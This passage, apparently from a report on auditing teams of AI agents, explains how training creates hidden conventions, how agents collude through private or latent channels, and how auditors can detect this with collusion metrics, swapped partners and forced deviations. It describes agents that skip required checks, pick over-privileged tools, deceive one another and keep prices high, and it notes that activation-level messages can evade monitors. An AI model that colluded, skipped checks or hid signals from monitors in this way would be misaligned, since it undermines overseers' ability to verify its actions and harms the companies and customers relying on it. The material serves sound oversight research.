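Sometimes this is enough, as the absence of crime in the Claude town suggests. The bans in Emergence World could have been clearer, although Nitta told Verdict that the agents had "clear rules". The prompt listed punching as a way to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if their character was driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". One role came with the advice "Take what you can". An agent that stole may have been following one instruction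 at the expense of another. An auditor can spot such contradictions but cannot tell from the text which instruction an agent will follow.

Clearer instructions might help only to a limited extent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents that could choose between a tool that was sufficient for the task and a more powerful one. Across eight domains, agents commonly chose the more powerful tool, and they did so more often after the weaker one had temporarily failed. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection after such failures, but further training to prefer the weaker tool reduced the problem substantially.

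An auditor can tell the two kinds of rule apart by checking what happens when an agent ignores the rule. The rule belongs to the access policy if ordinary software refuses the action, and is only a request if the action goes ahead. The auditor can test this without involving the agent, by attempting the forbidden action with the agent's credentials. In Emergence World, the software let agents vote only at the town hall, whatever they wrote, but it would carry out an arson for any agent at the building.

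### Tightening the rules

If permissions bind agents and instructions do not, the company could turn its instructions into permissions by removing actions until everything the team is permitted to do is acceptable. A configuration review would then prove the team safe, and nobody would need to study its behaviour.

This works for narrow tasks with few actions, and auditors should recommend it for them. Without the arson tool, none of the towns could have recorded an arson through it. The invoice company could use ordinary software to compare every approved draft with the invoice and the order, and to block the payment unless the supplier, amount and bank account all match. The convention between the drafter and the checker might survive, but it could no longer cause a payment that fails this comparison.

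A strict rule can block good actions that look like bad ones. Suppose the company handles 10,000 invoices a month and 20 drafts are wrong. Another 500 differ from the order for legitimate reasons, such as a delivery in two parts. The software stops all 20 errors, but it also sends the 500 correct drafts to a person. If the company relaxes the rule to allow part deliveries, somebody or something must judge whether a delivery really was partial, which is the sort of work the company wanted the checker for. Even the strict rule would allow payment of a fraudulent invoice that matched a fraudulent order.

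*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same tension. Agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools from the start. Restricting agents properly means deciding which tools they can see, whether the current step needs one, what inputs they may give it, how much data they get back and how much authority they can pass on. Assessments of these restrictions should therefore count false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

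Some unacceptable actions are also hard to separate from acceptable ones, however much effort is spent. The false claims in the Claude town were ordinary messages, and a permission to send messages covers true and false ones alike. Software could check a statement about credits against the ledger, but most statements have no such record. Cutting off communication would prevent the deception, but it would also stop the agents from sharing anything useful. The DeepMind researchers argue against this for their own system because the channels that spread the exploit also carried the warnings. They would rather structure and monitor the channels.

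A short list of approved tools can also be less restrictive than it looks. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider a list that includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In their example, an agent runs an approved program p and, if p finishes, gives the interpreter a dangerous program to run. The agent has used only approved tools, since the dangerous program counts as data. Predicting whether the dangerous program will run requires knowing whether p finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program and input. Harrison and colleagues' proof about access rights relied on the same kind of obstacle.

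Real agents have time limits and finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle if the dangerous programs can be recognised. Franco and Gershenson prove that it is still PSPACE-complete, even for an auditor who has a full description of the agent. This is a worst-case result, and the proof uses agents constructed to be difficult. It does not show that a particular invoice agent is hard to analyse, or rule out analysing agents limited to a short list of simple tools with no interpreter. However, an agent that writes software usually needs to run it, and programming was the main area in which Reid and colleagues found organisations deliberately building agent teams.

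Tighter rules are useful even when they cannot exclude every bad sequence, because they limit the damage. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) explains that controls outside the model keep their guarantees whatever the model does, but do not change its choices. If the invoice company caps each payment at £5,000 and makes 10,000 payments a month, it can prove that wrong payments will cost at most £50 million a month. To find out whether the likely loss is closer to £1,000 or £1 million, it has to measure how often the team makes wrong payments and how large they are.

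## How training shapes coordination and hides it

Habits that the invoice team's agents acquired in training affect how often the team makes wrong payments. The most direct way to produce such habits is cooperative reinforcement learning, which gives all the agents the same reward and adjusts their policies together.

### The shared objective

Written out step by step for n agents, the expected score that the procedure maximises is

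> J(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the whole team receives at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over all the runs these policies could produce. The training procedure can use everything all the agents see and do, but once training ends, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations alone.

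When several combinations of agent policies reach the same maximum, chance decides between them.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score 1 point only if they pull the same one. Two strangers can only pick at random, so they match one time in ten.

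Two agents that train together do much better. Once they happen to match slightly more often on one lever, training makes both more likely to pull it, until they always do. The game has ten such solutions, one per lever, and each gives J = 1. The rules treat every lever alike, so no one can predict from them which lever a trained pair will pull.

Hu and colleagues set the reward for one of the ten levers at only 0.9. Agents that trained together in the usual way scored 1.0 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

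Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play, in which each agent trains with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. The relabelling can swap any of the nine levers that pay 1 point, so an agent that favours one of them matches its partner only one time in nine and averages 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever keeps its label because no other lever pays the same, so agents in every run learn to pull it.

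This loses a tenth of a point and requires the developer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable. It also leaves some arbitrary choices in place. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds, in which players see each other's first choice before making their second. If they match in the first round, they can win the second by both repeating their choice or both switching. But an agent that repeats will lose the second round when paired with one that switches. Relabelling the levers does not help, because "repeat" means the same thing whatever the levers are called.

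The invoice team coordinates through the phrase "terms as before". The drafter first used it for reliable suppliers, which made it more likely to become the signal, but "see previous order" or a double space might have worked as well. If the company retrains the team from a different random start, the team may learn another signal or none. An auditor's list of suspicious phrases is therefore reliable only for the weights the auditor tested.

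The auditor could also pair the drafter from one training run with the checker from another, much as Hu and colleagues did with their players. A drop in the team's score would suggest that the original pair relied on a convention. It would not show that the convention was harmful, since a harmless one, such as a standard order for listing invoice details, could cause the same drop.

### Conventions between language models

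Language models learn from human text, so they might share conventions without any joint training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the best choice because it guarantees a net 5 points.

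Gemini 3 Pro consistently lit the bulb to signal a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob in one recorded game, took the light to mean a dog. Each model justified its choice as the natural one.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model with a settled idea of the natural code. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it lit the bulb whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Auditors should therefore not treat an agent's explanation of a team's convention as evidence that the convention exists.

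### Training a team of language models

Joint training can supply the missing convention. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent had one tool for sending messages and another for reading them. In one task, every agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted the full list in order. The reward was

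> R = S × (1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and u is the fraction of the team's token allowance that it used. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A team that succeeded with half its allowance scored 0.875.

Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, the agents in about 80% of teams each broadcast their number exactly once, and almost none read their messages first. The prompt contained an example of a broadcast, but the agents learned through training to send one, and to send it before reading. The trained teams solved 93% of new problems.

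Jha and colleagues also trained teams in which each agent earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself. These agents had the same tools, but many learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own, and the success rate was only 13%. The difference came from the reward, which is not part of the running system, so an auditor has to ask the developer for the training records to find out what it was.

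These records may not explain a particular habit, because of how the procedure shares out credit. For each problem, Jha and colleagues ran eight separate teams and gave every token written by every member of a team the same value, called its advantage:

> A = (team's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

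Suppose the invoice company trains its team this way. In four of eight runs the team pays 90% of invoices on time, and in the other four it pays 80%. The average is 85% and the standard deviation is five percentage points, so every token in the faster runs gets +1 and every token in the slower runs gets −1. If "terms as before" appears in three of the faster runs and one of the slower ones, training will on balance make the phrase more common, whether or not it affected the speed. Over many batches, the effects on phrases that make no difference should tend to cancel out, while a phrase that does speed up approval keeps becoming more common. The company's records would contain the scores and the text, but not an explanation of what the phrase was for.

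Developers can block some conventions in advance. Jha and colleagues gave the agents random names in each run so that they could not learn habits tied to a particular teammate. This resembles other-play and has the same weakness, because the developer must think of every feature that agents could base a convention on.

Agents can also behave alike without communicating. In a second task, the agents searched a maze for an exit, and every agent saw the doors in the same order. Teams that could not send messages did worse when the exit was behind the second door at the first junction, and much worse when it was behind the third, because the agents tended to try the first door first. Teams that could send messages divided up the branches. An auditor who sees several agents make the same choice should consider shared habits as well as hidden signals.

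The experiments used only two tasks, very small models and one training run per condition, so larger teams may develop different habits. The messages were also in ordinary text, so an auditor could read them and see that each agent broadcasts once, but could not tell from them what an agent would do if a teammate stayed silent or sent a false number.

### Trained orchestrators

A developer can also train only the orchestrator, the agent that organises the others. The best documented commercial example is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* describes a demonstration in which the system had to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. The orchestrator created 100 sub-agents, which researched in parallel, and the system compiled their results in a table.

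*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, explains that training changes only the orchestrator's weights, while those of the sub-agents stay frozen. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to training a football coach but not the players. The Kimi Team says it trains this way because training everything together can be unstable, and because a correct final answer does not prove that every sub-agent did its part well.

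The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

> r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, since it otherwise tends to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can collect that bonus by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards finished subtasks. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. The weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, which leaves only r_perf. An auditor who saw only the final reward would not learn that the orchestrator had once earned a bonus for creating sub-agents, though the habit of creating them might remain.

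The Kimi Team also limits how long a run can take, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take ten steps each and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 11 critical steps. If one sub-agent takes 28 steps and the other two take one each, it counts as 29, although the total work is the same. The orchestrator thus learns to divide work evenly without being instructed to. The training prompts also contained no instruction to work in parallel, but many of the tasks were too long for one agent to finish within the limits.

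On broad searches, this cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. It also raised the F1 score, which falls when the system misses right items or returns wrong ones, from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot has since released newer models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The company's product page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, gives a limit of 300 sub-agents and names the same training method.

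Freezing the sub-agents gives an auditor some protection. The invoice team's convention arose because the drafter and the checker both changed. Frozen sub-agents cannot learn a new response to a phrase, although the orchestrator could still discover wordings that exploit their existing habits. This protection disappears if the developer trains both sides, as in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains the main agent and up to 16 sub-agents together. A separate model judges whether each sub-agent's report could have been useful for the research, but it runs only during training.

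A trained orchestrator also writes part of the configuration during the run. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a kind of swarm in which the orchestrator chooses each new sub-agent's role, model, tools and context to suit the task. An auditor who reviews the settings before the run cannot read these choices because they have not been made yet. The auditor can still prove an upper limit on them if ordinary software restricts which tools the orchestrator may hand out, and can read them afterwards if the harness logs them.

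*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. None of the 84 sources Zhang had collected by 4 May 2026 described a method for explicitly training the decision to stop. A developer may have trained some of these decisions and left the rest to the model's general abilities, so each is worth asking about separately.

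Public documents often do not show whether agents were trained to coordinate. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public case of trained orchestration, but notes that Moonshot has not published enough to reproduce the training. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, Zhang found documentation of parallel agents and their harness, but no statement of whether the companies had trained the agents to coordinate.

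As Zhang points out, even a complete log cannot show what would have happened if the orchestrator had not created a sub-agent at a particular point. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in training by returning to an earlier point in a run, having the orchestrator decide again, and comparing what follows. An auditor who can rerun the system could do the same, but would need several reruns per decision because the sub-agents may respond differently each time.

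### Searching over written workflows

Another way to optimise a team is to search over its written parts, such as the prompts, the list of agents and the order in which they pass on work, without changing any weights. A program proposes a workflow, runs it on sample tasks, scores the results and tries variations on the best ones. The final workflow is a file that an auditor can read, compare with the previous version and check against the access policy.

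Suppose such a search finds that the invoice team is fastest when the checker reads the supplier notes before the invoice. The auditor can see this change in the file and can prove that the checker still has no power to release payments. But the auditor cannot tell from the file why the change makes the team faster. The checker may find the relevant order number sooner, or a friendly note may make it less likely to look for errors. The auditor has to run both versions on invoices with known errors to find out.

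*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a readable plan with a trained orchestrator. For each task, the orchestrator writes a structured text file that lists the agents and specifies each one's duty, how capable its model is, and which agents' results it receives. Ordinary software then checks the file and rejects it if, for example, an agent refers to results from a later step. A company could add its own rules here, such as a ban on any plan that leaves out the checker agent.

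The orchestrator writes a new plan for every task, however, and the rule that produces the plans is in its weights. An auditor could read a thousand plans and still fail to predict the next one. During training, Chen and colleagues change a single entry in a plan, such as by deleting one agent's access to another's results, and compare the rewards of the original and edited plans. An auditor could make the same kind of edit to find out how much an entry matters.

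### Passing internal states instead of text

In all these designs, the agents can exchange text. With latent communication, they pass on some of their activations, which are numbers a model computes while it runs.

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list called a hidden state. The model also stores two more sets of numbers for each token at each layer, called keys and values, in a key-value cache so that it can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. It writes by turning its latest hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picking a token.

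*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares 18 works on agents that send embeddings, hidden states or key-value caches to one another. Suppose a checking agent assigns 60% probability to "approve" and 40% to "reject". If it writes "approve", the next agent does not see how close the decision was. CIPHER, one of the methods Liu covers, would send an average of the two words' embeddings, weighted 60 to 40, which preserves the uncertainty.

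A key-value cache carries much more, because the receiver can continue as if it had read everything in the sender's context. If the checker has read a supplier's bank details and passes its whole cache to the drafter, the drafter may be able to use those details even though it never had permission to read them.

Latent communication can save time, because the sender does not have to write a message token by token and the receiver does not have to process it. It could also improve accuracy by preserving uncertainty and alternatives that a short message leaves out. Liu calculates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a message can contain many tokens and the receiver may be unable to use most of the information in a hidden state. Liu declines to rank the reported gains because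 the studies used different models, hardware and baselines.

The method needs access to the models' internals and works most easily between models of the same or similar design. It therefore suits agents built on a company's own models better than agents from competing suppliers.

When agents share a cache, an auditor mainly loses the transcript. A log might record that the drafter sent the checker a cache at 10:42, but the auditor would have no sentence to read. In the original invoice team, the signal to skip the check was "terms as before", which appears in the notes file, where somebody might eventually notice it. In a shared cache, that signal could be a slight shift in thousands of numbers. The auditor can save those numbers and test how changing them affects the checker, but an attacker who changed them would leave nothing odd in the text.

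Liu describes a compromise in which agents send each other latent messages but write their final answers and justifications in text. People can then read the team's stated reasons for a payment, but not the exchange that led to it.

The designs differ in how much they leave for an auditor to read:

| Design | Written down | Stored only in weights or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Team trained together, as by Jha and colleagues | Prompts, permissions and text messages | When each agent sends a message, and how the others respond to it |
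| Trained orchestrator with frozen sub-agents, as in *Kimi K2.5* | Instructions to sub-agents and their reports, if the harness logs them | When to create sub-agents, how to divide the work, and which reports to rely on |
| Trained orchestrator that writes a plan, as by Chen and colleagues | The plan for each task, before it runs | The rule that produces the plans, and how the agents carry them out |
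| Workflow search | The whole workflow, including prompts | How the models respond to the workflow |
| Latent communication | Final answers, and a record of who sent data to whom, if the harness logs it | The content of the messages, and how the receiver uses it |

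## Measuring coordination from messages and actions

Unless agents communicate only through activations, an auditor can usually record what they write to one another and what they do. The auditor can see coordination in these records without access to the weights. Bad coordination is hard to tell from good, because agents on a healthy team also make plans together and respond to one another. The auditor therefore needs something to compare the team with, such as its usual score or its behaviour after a deliberate change.

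### A team task with a known score

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audit teams of language models on a type of task called a distributed constraint optimisation problem. The task has a set of agents and a set of choices, each with a finite list of options and each controlled by one agent. It also has a score, which is a sum of local terms that each depend on only some of the choices:

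> F(x) = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₂, x₃) + …

Here x is the full list of choices, and the agents' job is to make F as large as possible.

In one task, the agents act for software engineers who must divide up work. Each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours. The agents discuss who should do what, and then each claims one piece of work or none. The team earns points for every piece claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for the work involved and for any piece that two agents claim. The other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies around hospitals.

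Few real jobs come with such an exact score. It is useful for research because an auditor can calculate what a finished run would have scored if one agent had chosen differently, without running the models again.

### Shortfall and coalition advantage

Nakamura and colleagues call a group of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices reduce the team's score by at least Δ:

> F(normal choices) − F(choices with the group colluding) ≥ Δ

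The auditor chooses the threshold Δ, which must be above zero. The normal choices are those the team makes under the same procedure when nobody colludes. If the normal score is 10 and Δ is 2, a group with an observed score of 7 meets the definition because its shortfall of 3 exceeds Δ. A group with an observed score of 9 would not, because its shortfall is only 1.

The formula measures less than its name suggests, since two agents who misunderstood the task could also lose the team 3 points. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a second measure to determine who bore the loss. An agent's *regret* is the best reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it earned. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it.

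Suppose A and B are the suspected group in a team of four that scored 7:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best reward from changing only its own choice | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The outsiders' average regret is 1.5 and the group's is 0, so the coalition advantage is 1.5. If all four agents had simply made mistakes, with a regret of 1 each, the shortfall might have been the same, but the coalition advantage would be 0.

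Coalition advantage can also miss unequal outcomes, because it compares each agent's result with the best that agent could still do, given what the others chose. If A and B take all the good work first, C and D may earn very little but have no regret, because nothing better was left.

The hospital task shows why an auditor needs both measures. Nakamura and colleagues told some groups to maximise their own reward. Groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, but the hospital's overall result stayed about as good as in honest runs, so a shortfall test would have missed them. The researchers told other groups to do damage even at their own expense. Those with the supplies agent made the overall result clearly worse but also hurt themselves, so a test of coalition advantage alone could have missed them.

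### Giving two agents a private channel

The main experiment tested whether agents collude when they have the opportunity but no instruction to do so. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on ten random versions of a task. In the control runs, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the test runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint about what to use it for. A third set of runs added an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward.

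They measured actions by coalition advantage. For messages, they had another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table counts the models whose results rose compared with the control runs:

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

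According to the abstract, most models tend to collude when given a secret channel. The rise in advantage for 11 models is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about one time in three.

In the paper's own statistical tests, averaged over the 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating, which reflects what the agents wrote, by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage, which reflects what they did, rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect on their actions could be zero or negative.

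Results varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its collusion rating did not change, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more, coordinated more readily and had a higher rating. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage on all three tasks, even with the instruction. Smaller models tended to gain more advantage from the channel than larger ones. The clearest case was GPT-4.1 mini, whose advantage rose by 2.18 points in a longer test of 50 versions (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because it had already scored high, so they treat the result as exploratory.

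Even the change in messages may be fairly innocent. In one private message from a run without the instruction, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and, as a good colleague would, suggests that its partner take another so that they "avoid duplicates". On one of the three rating scales, mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation" scores 2 points, so a rise of half a point could reflect ordinary teamwork. Human raters broadly agreed with the model's ratings on the simplest scale, but agreed less on the two about influencing or deceiving other agents.

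The pair also had more opportunity to talk than anyone else, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. An auditor could try to separate the two by giving another pair an extra channel that everybody can read. The researchers also did not measure whether the models realised they were being tested.

### Plans that agents do not carry out

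Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan in their messages to collude but then often choose actions that do not help the group. For example, agents running on Kimi K2 had instructions to collude but passed over better options and gained little, even when they could choose before everyone else.

Across the 19 models, a higher collusion rating did not go with a higher coalition advantage. The correlation was slightly negative, both with and without the instruction, and too weak to distinguish from zero. Messages and actions therefore give an auditor four possible combinations:

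| | Actions favour the group | Actions do not favour the group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages suggest collusion | Direct collusion | Collusion on paper |
| Messages look ordinary | Hidden collusion, or luck | No sign of collusion |

An audit that covers only messages will flag plans that have no effect and miss agents who coordinate without writing anything suspicious. Probes of the models' internal activations are one attempt to detect such agents. Failed attempts will be missed if the audit covers only actions, and they matter because the failure may be temporary. In the hospital task, groups of only ordinary departments struggled to achieve their aims because they had few useful actions, while groups with the supplies agent did much better. A company that finds agents colluding in their messages without success should be wary of giving them more permissions.

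Reading agents' messages can also change the outcome. In 40 paired runs, Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel of agents instructed to collude and post anything it flagged to the public channel. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 points to 0.4.

### Checking approvals against the evidence

When a rule defines the evidence an agent needs before acting, ordinary software can check whether the agent had that evidence. The auditor can then do without both an exact score and a model's opinion of the messages.

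*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests two agents that review each other's work over ten rounds. An agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner did it. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can send each other only about a thousand, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting the work. A program checks whether a log has arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and searching for them in the messages, where at least 99% of the pieces must appear exactly.

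The agents then learn whether the partner's work was correct, and a matching verdict earns 10 points. Since the work is correct about 87% of the time, accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. The agents remember earlier rounds and soon conclude that accepting blindly earns more. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of rounds, though never in the first. After Luo and colleagues trained the model with a reward for having the evidence instead of for guessing right, both agents did so in 1% of rounds.

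Whether this counts as collusion is debatable, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and the work was usually fine. But the measure suits the invoice company well. Its software could record whether the checker opened both the invoice and the order before approving a draft. A high share of approvals without opening either document would reveal the skipped checks, even if nobody had noticed the phrase "terms as before". The measure would fail if the checker learned to open the documents and ignore them.

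### Forcing one agent to deviate

The methods so far mostly compare finished runs. An auditor can also interfere with one agent during a run and watch how the others respond. Economists developed this test for pricing algorithms, which can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two competing firms whose pricing algorithms learned by trial and error. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only both firms' prices from the previous period, so it could face 225 situations. Neither had instructions to collude. After hundreds of thousands of periods, the firms' profits had settled about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

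High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting a rival is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, to the level that would maximize its immediate profit, and then let it return to its learned strategy. The rival cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm that made the forced cut lost more profit in later periods than it had gained from the cut.

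This pattern is evidence of a strategy because it gives each firm a reason not to undercut the other. If retaliation costs a firm more than it earns from a price cut, keeping prices high is sensible, and because high prices return afterwards, coordination can continue after an occasional cut. Two other results support this reading. Algorithms with no memory, which could not punish a price cut, charged close to the competitive price. And after a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further, which would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their earlier level.

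### Controls for the forced deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms, forcing one algorithm in each pair to cut its price. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of them, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%. When they froze the algorithms and added controls, the pattern looked much less like punishment.

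One algorithm was first forced to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival, so the rival should have no reason to retaliate. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, and both prices then returned as before. The price cut is therefore not a specific response to cheating. It could still be punishment, because a rule could in principle punish every departure, including those that help the rival.

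They also worked out where each pair would end up starting from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same price or the same repeating cycle of prices. Such a pair will return to that price or cycle after any disturbance, so the return is weak evidence about why the rival cut its price. Even pairs with random strategies returned 70% of the time.

The strongest evidence against the punishment theory comes from longer deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each frozen rival, which might involve several price changes in a row, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The rival's response therefore deters a single careless price cut but not a well-planned series of changes, and prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries such a series.

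Finally, they paired algorithms from separate training runs. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar effect, although their algorithms were still learning and partly rebuilt their coordination with the new partner. The high prices depended on two strategies that had been trained together, much like the conventions in the lever game.

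A forced deviation on its own shows only that agents respond to each other and that one particular deviation is unprofitable. Before claiming that an agent has a rule for punishing deviations, an auditor should also force a harmless deviation, test longer deviations and change the agent's partner. The result may depend on the learning method. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern method and found learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Most of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied also passed this one-period test. Customers pay too much whether or not the agents have a rule for punishing, but the remedy may differ, because separating a pair doesn't help if each agent uses the same strategy with its next partner.

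### Sellers that run on language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market. The agents were told to maximise long-term profit and could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the result also held with the newer GPT-5.2. Small changes in the prompt affected prices a lot. Agents whose prompt stressed profit charged more than those whose prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

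A language-model agent writes down its plans, so an auditor can also change those plans. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount.

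They also deleted the agent's other notes each time, so the implanted sentence was not the only change. But the deletion was the same in both experiments and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the plan must have had some effect. This is stronger evidence than the plan alone, which could have been a rationalisation. Auditors can investigate signs of collusion in a written plan the same way, by changing the plan and checking whether the agent's actions follow.

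Fish and colleagues also found signs of reward and punishment in ordinary play. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own in the next period, by about a tenth as much with the first prompt and a fiftieth with the second. The response persisted for several periods. This is a correlation in past prices, so it is weaker evidence than a response to a change the experimenters made. Asking the model would not have helped detect this, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

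### Removing the notes and replacing the checker

The invoice company can use the same approach on a copy of its system, with the weights frozen so that the agents cannot adapt during the test. Suppose the auditor prepares 1,000 drafts, plants errors in 100 of them and makes the queue long. The auditor then runs the same batch several times, changing one thing each time. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

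| Change | Wrong drafts approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Remove the supplier notes | 3 |
| Keep the facts in the notes but reword them | 4 |
| Replace the checker with one from another training run | 5 |
| Keep the checker but replace the drafter | 6 |

Removing the notes shows that they affect approvals, but it also takes away facts the checker may need. Rewording them keeps the facts, so the fall to 4 suggests that the checker was responding to the wording. The auditor can discover this without knowing which phrase matters.

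The result of replacing the checker is ambiguous by itself, because the new checker may just be more careful. In the last row, the original checker catches nearly all the errors when it works with a different drafter, so the problem lies in the combination. If it had also approved wrong drafts from other drafters, the auditor would have found a careless checker rather than a convention. Luo and colleagues did find a behaviour that persisted with a different partner, though a welcome one. Their trained agent kept refusing to accept work without the log even when its partner was untrained and accepted everything.

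The replacement should resemble the original as closely as possible. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that sellers find it harder to keep prices high when one values future profits less than the other. Swapping in a very different agent could therefore break up coordination for reasons unrelated to a learned signal. A checker built on the same model and trained on the same score, but from a different random start, gives a cleaner comparison.

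Once the auditor suspects that a phrase is a signal, they can test it with a forced deviation, adding "terms as before" to notes where the drafter left it out and deleting it where the drafter put it in. As with the forced price rise, a control is useful, such as adding an unrelated phrase of the same length. If the checker skips the comparison after any unfamiliar remark, the phrase is not a special signal.

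If removing the notes doesn't change approvals, the result is harder to interpret, because the drafter might also be signalling through the order of the drafts. The auditor would have to block both channels at once to see the effect.

### The intended goal and a fair baseline

All these tests depend on the auditor knowing what the team is supposed to do. The invoice team was trained on the share of invoices paid on time. If an honest team pays 90% on time and the convention raises this to 96%, the team will score better than normal on a shortfall test based on that share. Measuring coalition advantage will not reveal the convention either, because all three agents receive the same reward and the loss falls on the company, which is not one of the agents. The convention appears as a shortfall only if the auditor's score counts wrong payments heavily enough.

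The auditor also needs a reasonable baseline for normal behaviour. Last month's records are a poor one if the agents were already using the convention then. The pricing researchers could calculate the competitive price exactly because they had written the market's rules, but an auditor of real shops would have to estimate it from costs and demand. An error in that estimate could make honest sellers look collusive or hide a real overcharge.

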